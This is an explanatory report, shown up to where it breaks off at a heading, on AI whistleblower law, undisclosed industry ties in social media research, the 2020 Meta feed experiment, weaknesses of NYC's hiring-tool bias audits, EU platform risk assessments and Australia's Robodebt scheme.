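Neither the interviews nor the disputed dismissals can establish whether staff can report harm that their employer would rather not find. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined, some because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants refused to be recorded. The study may therefore have missed the most frightened employees, and contented ones who saw no reason to take part. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had an ethical concern, and they warn that their results do not show how common any concern is.

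Counting scandals would not reveal much about how often companies suppress findings either. Suppose one company suppresses two findings a year and its staff expose half of them, while another suppresses ten and its staff expose one in ten. Each has one scandal a year. A third company may have none because it treats its findings honestly, because its staff are afraid to speak up, or because nobody there studies harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI may appear in so many of these stories partly because they hired researchers who were able to object.

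### Which disclosures does the law protect?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that train the most powerful AI models. They may report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with the relevant authority inside the company. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The Act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who studies loneliness would probably not qualify.

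An older California law protects employees in every industry, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that somebody has broken a law or regulation.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 also concerns breaches of law, but it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It covers areas such as consumer protection, product safety, public health and privacy, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. An employer that dismisses someone who has made a protected report has to prove that it had a legitimate reason. This could decide a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the employer gives one reason and the staff suspect another.

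Ordinary harm to wellbeing often falls outside all these rules. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot makes its heaviest users slightly lonelier, and managers decide not to publish the study. Even if the chatbot has affected a million people, this is not a catastrophic incident, and making people lonelier or leaving a study unpublished is not generally illegal. The researcher would need to connect the finding to a breach of some law. For example, if the company had advertised the chatbot as a cure for loneliness, the researcher could report a suspected breach of consumer law.

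More specific laws widen the protection a little. The AI Act bans systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, so an employee could report a company that had none.

Whether a report is protected also depends on who receives it. California's two laws protect reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, and the EU directive allows disclosure to the public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. None of these laws lists private evaluators such as METR as protected recipients, so an employee who wants to show an evaluator a troubling result will usually need the employer's permission.

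## How independent is academic research on technology companies?

About half of the social media papers in leading scientific journals have at least one author with a recent tie to a technology company, and most of those papers do not mention the tie. Readers therefore cannot assume that a university team is independent of the companies it studies, though a tie does not make the research wrong.

### Counting the ties

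In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for links between each author and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through funding, employment or papers written with company staff. They checked every funding and employment link by hand against a second source.

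A paper had a "disclosable tie" if any of its authors had such a link within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. The link did not have to involve the platform studied, because findings about one platform can affect its competitors. For example, a Google grant would count as a tie for a paper about Twitter.

| Where the link to a company appears | Share of papers |
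|---|---|
| A company employee is an author | 8% |
| The competing-interests statement declares it | 13% |
| Anywhere in the paper, including the two places above | 20% |
| Public records show a disclosable tie | 49% |

The gap between the last two rows is the "nearly one-third" in the headline of a *Science* news story, which UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) quotes. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

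Most of these authors may not have been hiding anything. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) found articles that thanked a company for funding but declared no competing interests, and guessed that researchers often think such ties are irrelevant to their work. The most common tie was a past collaboration, such as writing a paper with a Google engineer, which is a weaker reason for doubt than a grant or a salary.

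Counting papers also makes industry ties look more widespread than counting people. Only 21% of authors had a tie, but if authors with and without ties teamed up at random, 61% of four-author papers would include at least one author with a tie (1 − 0.79^4). Long relationships were rarer still. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years each author had worked with or received money from each company, 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total.

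However, that small group is prominent, and authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie. Companies may seek out well-known scientists, or access to company data may help scientists become well known, but the study cannot show which.

The 49% figure is probably too low. The researchers checked their search of public records against the CVs of journal editors who list their grants, and found that the search had caught only 14% of the years in which a company funded an editor. Many of the missing grants may have gone to people already counted as having a tie, so the true share of papers is not necessarily several times higher.

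Outsiders can't check the list of industry ties because the team withheld the data to avoid identifying individuals. The team also declared its own links to the industry. For example, Jevin West worked on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, though he received none of the money himself.

### Editors, reviewers and readers

Companies' academic partners also help decide which papers get published. The study identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34% of these editors had a tie to one of the four companies. About a third of the papers went to an editor whose tie was recent enough to disclose, but none of the published articles disclosed the tie. Some editors with ties also handled papers by their own recent co-authors, which journals expect editors to avoid. The study found no editors without ties doing this.

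Using a statistical model, the study estimates that about 80% of the 295 papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie, with a likely range of 74–85%. Authors or editors had known ties in 194 of the papers. Reviewers are usually anonymous, so the study estimated their ties from the 82 who had agreed to be named, about 30% of whom had a recent tie. If each of the other 101 papers had two reviewers, and each reviewer had a 30% chance of a tie, about half of those papers (1 − 0.7² = 0.51) would have at least one reviewer with a tie. That gives a rough total of 83%, close to the model's estimate.

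The figure for reviewers is the least secure in the study, because reviewers who sign their names may differ from those who don't. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that at most one paper in five is likely to be free of industry influence, which goes further than their evidence. They counted ties, and some ties may have had no influence, such as a reviewer having co-written a paper with a Microsoft employee four years earlier.

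Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention as the others, in citations, news stories, social media posts, policy documents and Wikipedia articles. If half of all papers have ties, those papers get about two-thirds of the attention. Company publicity could explain this, but so could better data or more famous authors.

### Ties and topics

The study offers limited evidence that companies' money and data affect which questions researchers ask. It sorted the papers into five topics based on the earlier works they cited. If ties to companies were unrelated to topic, about half the papers on each topic should have had such ties.

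Ties were more common than that in research on the sharing of misinformation, much of which tests why people pass on false headlines. They were sparse in research on platform dynamics, or how networks are structured and how information moves through them. This fits the worry that companies support research on users' behaviour and neglect research on their products. But researchers who model networks may simply need less help from companies. The study can't show whether companies changed researchers' interests or chose researchers who already shared theirs.

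Ties to companies were about as common in mental health research as in the field as a whole. The study therefore provides no evidence that companies have been unusually keen or reluctant to fund research on wellbeing. It also doesn't show that this research is unbiased, because a group of papers with a typical number of ties can still lean towards reassuring results.

Finding such a bias would require comparing what papers with and without industry ties conclude about the same question, as Oostrom did with trials of the same drugs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not attempt this. Bak-Coleman has called for journals to audit the social media research they have published and correct papers that broke their disclosure rules, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Readers would learn from the corrections which papers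 to treat with more caution, but not which results are wrong.

### The 2020 feed experiment

A company can affect a study's result without changing the analysis, as one well-known collaboration shows. Before the 2020 US election, researchers at Meta proposed a partnership to Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who led a team of academics. In July 2023, *Science* published one of the team's experiments, by Andrew Guess and colleagues.

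From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group of Facebook users saw posts in reverse chronological order, while a control group kept Facebook's usual feed, which is ranked by an algorithm. The main result, according to *Context matters in social media*, an editorial in *Science* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), was that people with the chronological feed spent less time on the site, but their political attitudes did not change substantially. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

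Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the project's findings added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful "affective" polarisation, or hostility towards the other political side. In the same statement, quoted in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, he conceded that the wider questions were "not fully settled". Columbia Journalism Review reported that some of the academics strongly disagreed with Clegg's reading.

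However, the control group's feed had changed. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking, known as "break glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to track views of links to more than a thousand news sources, and found that the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. The temporary measures may therefore explain part of the difference that Guess's team reported.

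The public still knows little about most of these measures. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that he helped to write. One demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that they contained hate speech or incitement. Another demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud. Facebook dropped the keyword measure on 30 November and the hate-speech measure in early December, so the control feed changed more than once during the experiment.

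### The replies

The researchers stood by their results. Their paper had warned that the findings might differ if Facebook had ranked posts in another way. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and the academics said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which reposts a *Wall Street Journal* story, reports that Holden Thorp, the journal's editor-in-chief, saw no need for a correction but wanted people who cited the paper before the 2024 election to know about the problem.

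These replies do not answer one criticism. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, part of a later exchange about the project, points out that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. If Meta had told the researchers about them, readers should have been told too. Readers could not learn from a general warning about other ranking systems that the system changed during the study.

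Critics have also overstated their case. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the measures "secret", but the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in October 2020 that Meta had such measures, although most of the details were unknown. They also compare the measures to putting filters on a factory only while somebody measures its pollution. That describes the effect on the measurement well, but the purpose of the measures was to calm the platform. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, the senior author of the critical study, applauded Facebook for them, according to University College Dublin.

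In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, part of the same exchange, two of the project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), deny that they let Meta control how they coded their variables. But they agree with their critics that companies have too much power over access to data.

### Which conclusions survive?

The experiment is still good evidence of what happened when people switched from the Facebook feed of late 2020, with its emergency measures, to a chronological one, though that is a narrow question. Random assignment makes that comparison sound, whatever Meta did to the feed.

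The finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content may well hold at other times, but the difference would probably be smaller. In the experiment, the algorithm's feed contained 41% less of this content than the chronological feed, so if it made up 10% of the chronological feed, it made up 5.9% of the algorithm's. If the emergency measures reduced the algorithm's share by 24% throughout the experiment, that share would have been 7.8% without them, or 22% less than in the chronological feed. If the measures had an effect only from election day, 3 November, the difference without them would have been about 32%.

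These sums are rough because Guess's team counted posts by users whom Facebook had repeatedly flagged, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites rated poorly for accuracy. Election falsehoods may also have surged in November, in which case the 24% understates the measures' effect.

The result on political attitudes applies only to that feed and those three months. If Facebook's normal algorithm makes people more hostile than the emergency version did, the experiment could have missed that effect. The same limits apply to a companion experiment, in which about 23,000 users saw no reshared posts for three months and their opinions did not detectably change. Stroud and Tucker said in 2023 that they did not know why changing the algorithm had so little effect on attitudes, but suggested the study's length might be one reason (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four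 Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*). Clegg's broader claim about polarisation therefore needs other evidence.

The deactivation experiment described earlier is less exposed to this problem, because it measured people's mood before the election and most of the known changes came afterwards.

### Who funds research on AI?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known study of company money in AI research, makes a deliberately provocative comparison between technology companies and the tobacco industry, which responded to evidence about lung cancer by funding scientists. The tobacco industry's research council gave most of its money to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, the industry's side showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

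"The Grey Hoodie Project" (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined the funding of research faculty in four leading computer science departments, at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. Another 16 had published on AI ethics but disclosed too little about their funding to be classified. The share for all 49 could therefore be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 16 had such funding, to 71%, if all of them did.

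A wider definition, which included PhD funding and any past job or internship, raised the figure to 32 out of 33. This figure is weak evidence of bias, because the definition counts a summer internship ten years ago the same as a current grant.

The tobacco comparison is a useful guide to what to look for, but it can't establish that technology companies have the same motives. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies intended to influence academics. Historians know what tobacco executives intended because lawsuits exposed their memos. The harms also differ, since a death from lung cancer is much easier to identify than damage from a recommendation algorithm.

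Newer counts cover far more papers but use narrower definitions. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

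Counting authors' employers gives a higher figure. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 28% of papers on language technology had at least one author from industry, and more than a third did in 2024. Neither count includes past grants or collaborations, so they are not comparable with the 49% for social media. Most of these papers are also about building AI systems, and company funding matters less for a paper on faster translation than for one on whether chatbots make people lonely.

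### The case for working with companies

Some of the most useful experiments are very hard to run without the company's cooperation. Academics can pay people to leave Facebook, but that measures the effect of the whole product. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such average effects are too broad to show engineers or regulators what to change. Testing one feature usually means altering the product, as the researchers did in OpenAI's trial with MIT.

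That trial would have given all its MIT authors a disclosable tie if the definition covered OpenAI, though its findings were not especially favourable to ChatGPT. Despite their criticism, Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want universities and industry to separate completely, partly because academics would lose access to data.

Much of the independence of research done with a company depends on the terms of the collaboration. In the 2020 project, Meta had to approve every experiment, and the academic leaders could recruit only people who had already taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing programme. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called this "independence by permission". But according to the journalist Ingram, he also found that Meta supplied virtually all the data the academics requested and did not try to influence the research. Both judgements can be right, because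 a company that supplies data and does not interfere has still decided which study takes place. Meta arranged no such partnership for the 2024 election.

The terms of data access can limit what researchers can study. In a current project, Meta is giving four laboratories data on teenage users through the Center for Open Science, but the laboratories are not allowed to ask what posts those teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that content close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others. Privacy may justify the restriction, but the laboratories will be unable to test whether such posts do harm.

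Researchers have begun to find ways to experiment on platforms without needing the companies' permission. In November 2025 *Science* published an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X as they scrolled, without the company's involvement (Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*). Changing how much partisan hostility people saw altered their feelings towards the other party. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España said the finding directly challenged the results of the Meta collaboration.

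The results of the two experiments can both be right, because they tested different changes on different platforms. A chronological feed reorders all posts, while the extension targeted hostile political ones. The extension can reach only people who use X in a browser and agree to install it, and it can reorder only the posts X has already sent them.

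## Do laws that require audits produce accurate ones?

Laws that require audits of AI systems have so far done more to get reports produced than to make them accurate. The best-studied example is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring and promotion software. Employers decide whether the law applies to them, auditors can combine data in ways that hide bias, and a bad result has no consequences under the law.

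### What Local Law 144 requires

The city council passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a city agency, can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

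Auditors must compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The 2020 pymetrics audit left out those combinations. Auditors do not have to look for bias related to age or disability. The rules also do not specify exactly what the auditor should test. Cen and Alur point out that it could be the tool alone, the whole hiring process around it, or part of that process.

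The law forbids auditors to have a financial stake in the employer or in the audit's outcome, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists who worked under the law, and learned that some employers had treated another of their own departments as the independent auditor. Some auditors also sold advice to the companies they audited and saw no conflict in that. A 2002 US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

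### Who decides whether a tool is covered?

The law applies only to software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives equal weight to a program's score and a recruiter's rating could therefore conclude that it needs no audit, even though it would need one if it gave the score slightly more weight. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion because they cannot see the weights an employer uses.

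Software vendors lobbied for a narrow definition, according to Groves and colleagues. Civil society groups wanted the city to drop the word "substantially" because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers in late 2023 and spend up to 30 minutes per employer searching for the required documents. Among 391 employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

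The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have sent notices only to people who applied, which the students did not do. The sample also consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell University graduates. When the researchers arranged for the employers to be asked directly, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them, which nobody outside the companies could check. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that complied but cannot tell how many were required to.

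### How pooled data can hide bias

Auditors report each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule. The city lets an employer rely on data that a vendor has pooled from several clients, as long as the employer contributes its own. Suppose two employers use the same tool and get these results:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
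|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 36 of 100 (36%) | 0.60, against women |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.67, against men |
| Pooled | 100 of 200 (50%) | 216 of 400 (54%) | 0.93, against men |

Both employers' ratios are well below 0.8, but their biases run in opposite directions and almost cancel out, so both could publish a ratio of 0.93. A woman thinking of applying to employer A would read that women did slightly better than men.

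*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with real applicants. It analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all scored by pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or block the research. Across all jobs combined, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No other group's ratio fell below 0.8.

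The researchers then looked at each job separately, which is how US guidelines define discrimination. In about 11% of jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. These jobs received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates. With several hundred jobs tested, some would look biased by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, the share of jobs would have been about 18%. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports that Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, compared the pattern to a model that selects too many of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs.

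These figures do not contradict the Northeastern team's audit of pymetrics, which checked how the company built its models. A model can pass a fairness test on the data used to build it and still treat later applicants unequally. An auditor can detect this only by analysing records of real applicants separately for each job. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to require this kind of analysis, and note that the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and job-by-job ratios.

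### Missing data and flattering measures

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and leaving them out of an audit can change its result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of the 100 men and 45 of the 100 women who stated their sex. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is then 0.90. If another 100 women left the question blank and the tool selected 25 of them, the true rate for women is 70 out of 200, or 35%, and the true ratio is 0.70. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race.

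For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They calculated that many of the tools could breach the four-fifths rule once they accounted for the missing applicants. They also criticised unclear pooling, poor use of test data, and measures that did not match how employers use the tools.

Some of the data was made up. One auditor told Groves and colleagues about a client that had no records of applicants' sex, so it assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Other auditors reported that people in the field still guessed race and sex from names, although the rules forbid it. The guidance also gave almost no direction on which records to sample. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".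 The interviewee added that their own firm would never do so, but readers of a published audit report could not tell whether an auditor had.

For tools that produce a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor works out what share of each group scored above the median and compares those shares. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked at Holistic AI, a company that carries out such audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the shares is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

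### What follows from a bad result?

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their tools' ratios, but does not itself set a minimum ratio or require anyone to fix or abandon a biased tool. Its supporters expected publication to reduce bias because applicants could avoid biased employers, and employers would then demand fairer software. This depends on applicants finding and understanding the reports. The students in Wright's study clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages per search, often without finding a report, and the researchers judged that none of the reports explained enough to help a job seeker make a decision.

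A bad ratio can have consequences under other laws, which gives an employer a reason to hide it. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a 10% chance of paying that maximum, its expected cost is about $55,000. If publishing a ratio of 0.7 would add more than that to the expected cost of discrimination claims, an employer that cared only about money would not publish it.

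Some employers seem to have reasoned this way. Of the 386 ratios in the published reports that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told the interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

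Wright and colleagues say that this does not prove selective publication. Employers with fairer tools may be more willing to have them audited, and pooled data would also push ratios up. The rules allow employers to leave out ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and employers omitted a fifth of the ratios on this basis. The exclusion is statistically sound because a ratio based on a handful of people means little, but most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups, so the audits are least informative about them.

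Employers' legal risk under other laws has also changed. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can act against a hiring practice that has an unjustified unequal effect, known as disparate impact, even if nobody intended it. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Trump administration is attacking this protection. She is defending a policy she helped to carry out, but her claim can be checked against the administration's public 2025 executive order on the subject. If federal enforcement weakens, employers will have less reason either to hide a bad ratio or to correct it.

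State law fills part of the gap. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers in New York may be liable for an AI tool's discriminatory effect unless they can show that the tool is job-related and necessary, and that no alternative with a less discriminatory effect would do. Private lawsuits also continue. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, has been suing Workday since 2023, saying that companies using its screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs.

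### Who checks the audits?

In Gujarat, auditors became more honest under a system that included independent re-checks of their readings. New York City checked some of its audits, but not well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and identified one problem, while the state's auditors identified at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

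According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 17 concerned audit quality, auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had published the results. DCWP had mostly not used its own investigation procedures or consulted the city's technology office, which had offered expertise. Even the state's count may be too low for the whole city, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. Neither review could catch an employer that had published nothing.

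DCWP relied mainly on complaints but received very few. The Comptroller's staff found one likely reason when they called the city's 311 helpline pretending to have a complaint about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to take the matter up with the employer.

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had forced it to rely on complaints. The point about resources is fair, but an agency that relies on complaints will see little evidence of non-compliance if those complaints don't reach it, whatever employers are doing. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of published audits. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to investigate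 fully the potential violations that the state had found.

DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes his first ten months. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division can handle data-heavy investigations. The firm lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the city's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

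Better enforcement could fix the problem of unread audits, but it would do less about the gaps in the law. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but it does not amend Local Law 144. Employers can still avoid that law through how they weigh a tool's score, and it still does not require them to act on a published ratio of 0.5.

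The law has had some good effects. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it had prompted clients to document their systems and talk about them in new ways. Some clients who were reluctant to share data gave full access once early results showed a problem. Another interviewee described the law as a poor first attempt that would make later ones better. Outsiders could criticise 116 audits only because the law had made employers publish them.

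### The EU's Digital Services Act

Unlike New York's law, the Digital Services Act names mental and physical wellbeing among the risks that companies must assess, and it gives a regulator power to act on what it finds. Each year, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including those that arise from their design and algorithms, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also assess these risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

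An outside firm then audits the platform's compliance once a year. The platform chooses the firm and pays for the audit, but the Act restricts the relationship more than Local Law 144 does. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, the same firm must not audit a platform for more than ten years in a row, and it must not have sold the platform related services in the previous year. A platform that receives recommendations has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

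Platforms published the first round of assessments and audits in late 2024. A coalition of civil society groups read the assessments and complained that they focused on harmful material posted by users and paid too little attention to the platforms' own design. The groups also wanted data on whether the safeguards worked, which a list of safeguards does not provide. For example, an auditor could have confirmed that Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder was available and functioning while almost no teenagers used it.

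The yearly audits do not measure users' wellbeing either. An auditor can accurately report that a company followed a procedure without finding out whether its users are worse off.

The Commission itself has challenged risk assessments. In April 2024 it opened a case against TikTok over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos. TikTok had launched the rewards without first assessing whether they might be addictive. It suspended them within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The case was quick because the Commission only had to establish that the risk assessment was missing.

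Judging the quality of an assessment takes longer. The Commission opened a wider investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and announced provisional findings two years later. It said that TikTok had not adequately assessed how endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could harm users' wellbeing. In particular, it said, TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok rejected the findings as false, and it has the right to contest them before any final decision.

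The Commission objected to the choice of measure, a problem the yearly audit is poorly designed to catch. Night-time use is only a proxy for harm, but a better one than the number of safety features, and TikTok already had the data. By contrast, the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, the platform's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not the platform's effect on users' wellbeing.

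### Assessments that organisations write themselves

Many laws require an impact assessment instead of an audit, and the organisation that wants to use the system usually writes it. In Canada, for example, federal agencies fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score and a separate score for safeguards. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the agency may deduct 15% from the risk score.

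That deduction can change what the agency has to do. A project that scores 55% of the maximum for risk is in level III of four, where a person must make the final decision. With the deduction, its score falls below 50%, which puts it in level II, where the system may decide alone. The rule gives agencies a good reason to add safeguards, but also a reason to overstate them. Canada limits the problem by requiring agencies to publish their completed assessments and, from level II upwards, to have an expert review the system.

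The EU's AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They will have to describe who might be affected, what harm could result and what they would do about it, and send the results to a regulator. The Act does not require an independent auditor to check the assessment. Most private employers will not have to do one for hiring software, although the Act classes such software as high-risk. The duty will start later than planned because an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk rules, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

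Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required organisations to carry out yearly assessments of systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The legislature delayed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that drops the yearly assessments and relies on notices and explanations to the people affected. The new law is due to start in January 2027.

According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), Connecticut's new law on employment tools, which takes effect in October 2027, also relies on notices. It requires no bias audit, but a court that hears a discrimination claim may take an employer's anti-bias testing into account. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, one that New York's law does not provide. The Connecticut law also lets employers choose the test, and an employer that has run several can show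 the court the most favourable result.

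## Do governments and hospitals check the systems they use?

Government agencies and hospitals often adopt automated systems without checking whether the results are right, even though they do not aim to profit from them. An agency may have promised savings that depend on the system working. If the system proved inaccurate, the minister who announced it would have to admit a mistake, and managers who have spent years on it may be reluctant to abandon it. A hospital without the staff to test a product may rely on the vendor's figures. The people affected have little ability to leave in protest. A welfare claimant, for example, cannot switch to another welfare department.

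### How Robodebt produced false debts

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who had earned more than they declared while on benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, relied on a simple automated calculation, not machine learning. Catherine Holmes, who led a public inquiry into the scheme, concluded in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) that it was "neither fair nor legal".

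Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax records often showed only what an employer had paid over a year. The Department of Human Services (DHS) asked people to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or confirmed only the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The software spreads the $13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned an undeclared $500 in each fortnight on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in all, although she owes nothing. DHS could also add a 10% penalty.

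Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt was to cover about 867,000 cases with as little staff involvement as possible. The government expected it to save $1.1 billion, an average of about $1,270 per case, including cases in which nobody owed anything. Holmes thought the earlier investigations had probably already found most of the money. Officials had in effect estimated savings from many discrepancies without establishing how many were debts.

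### What happened to the warnings

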